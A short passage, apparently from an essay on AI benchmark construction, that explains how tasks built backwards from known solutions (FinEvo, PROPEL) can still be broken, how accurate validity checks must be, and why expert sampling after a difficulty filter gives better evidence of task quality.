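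Building a task backwards from a known solution avoids this limit. FinEvo starts with a finished workbook and removes parts of it, and PROPEL's software tasks start with a working program, so a solution exists even if no model can find it. The solver may still lack the information to find it, as with the missing cost ratios. A separate validity check can remove many such tasks, but it has to be very accurate. If it catches 90% of the broken tasks in the earlier example and rejects no valid ones, the broken share of the hard tasks falls from 36% to 5% with the first solver, but with the stronger one it is still 18%, down from 69%.

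Expert review is therefore most useful after the difficulty filter, where the broken tasks have accumulated. If an expert carefully checks 30 accepted tasks chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, the broken share is probably below 10%. The same result on 30 tasks chosen before the filter would be much weaker evidence about the accepted tasks. If 5% of candidates were broken, a sample of 30 would contain no broken tasks about one time in five, even though half of the tasks that defeat the stronger solver would be broken.
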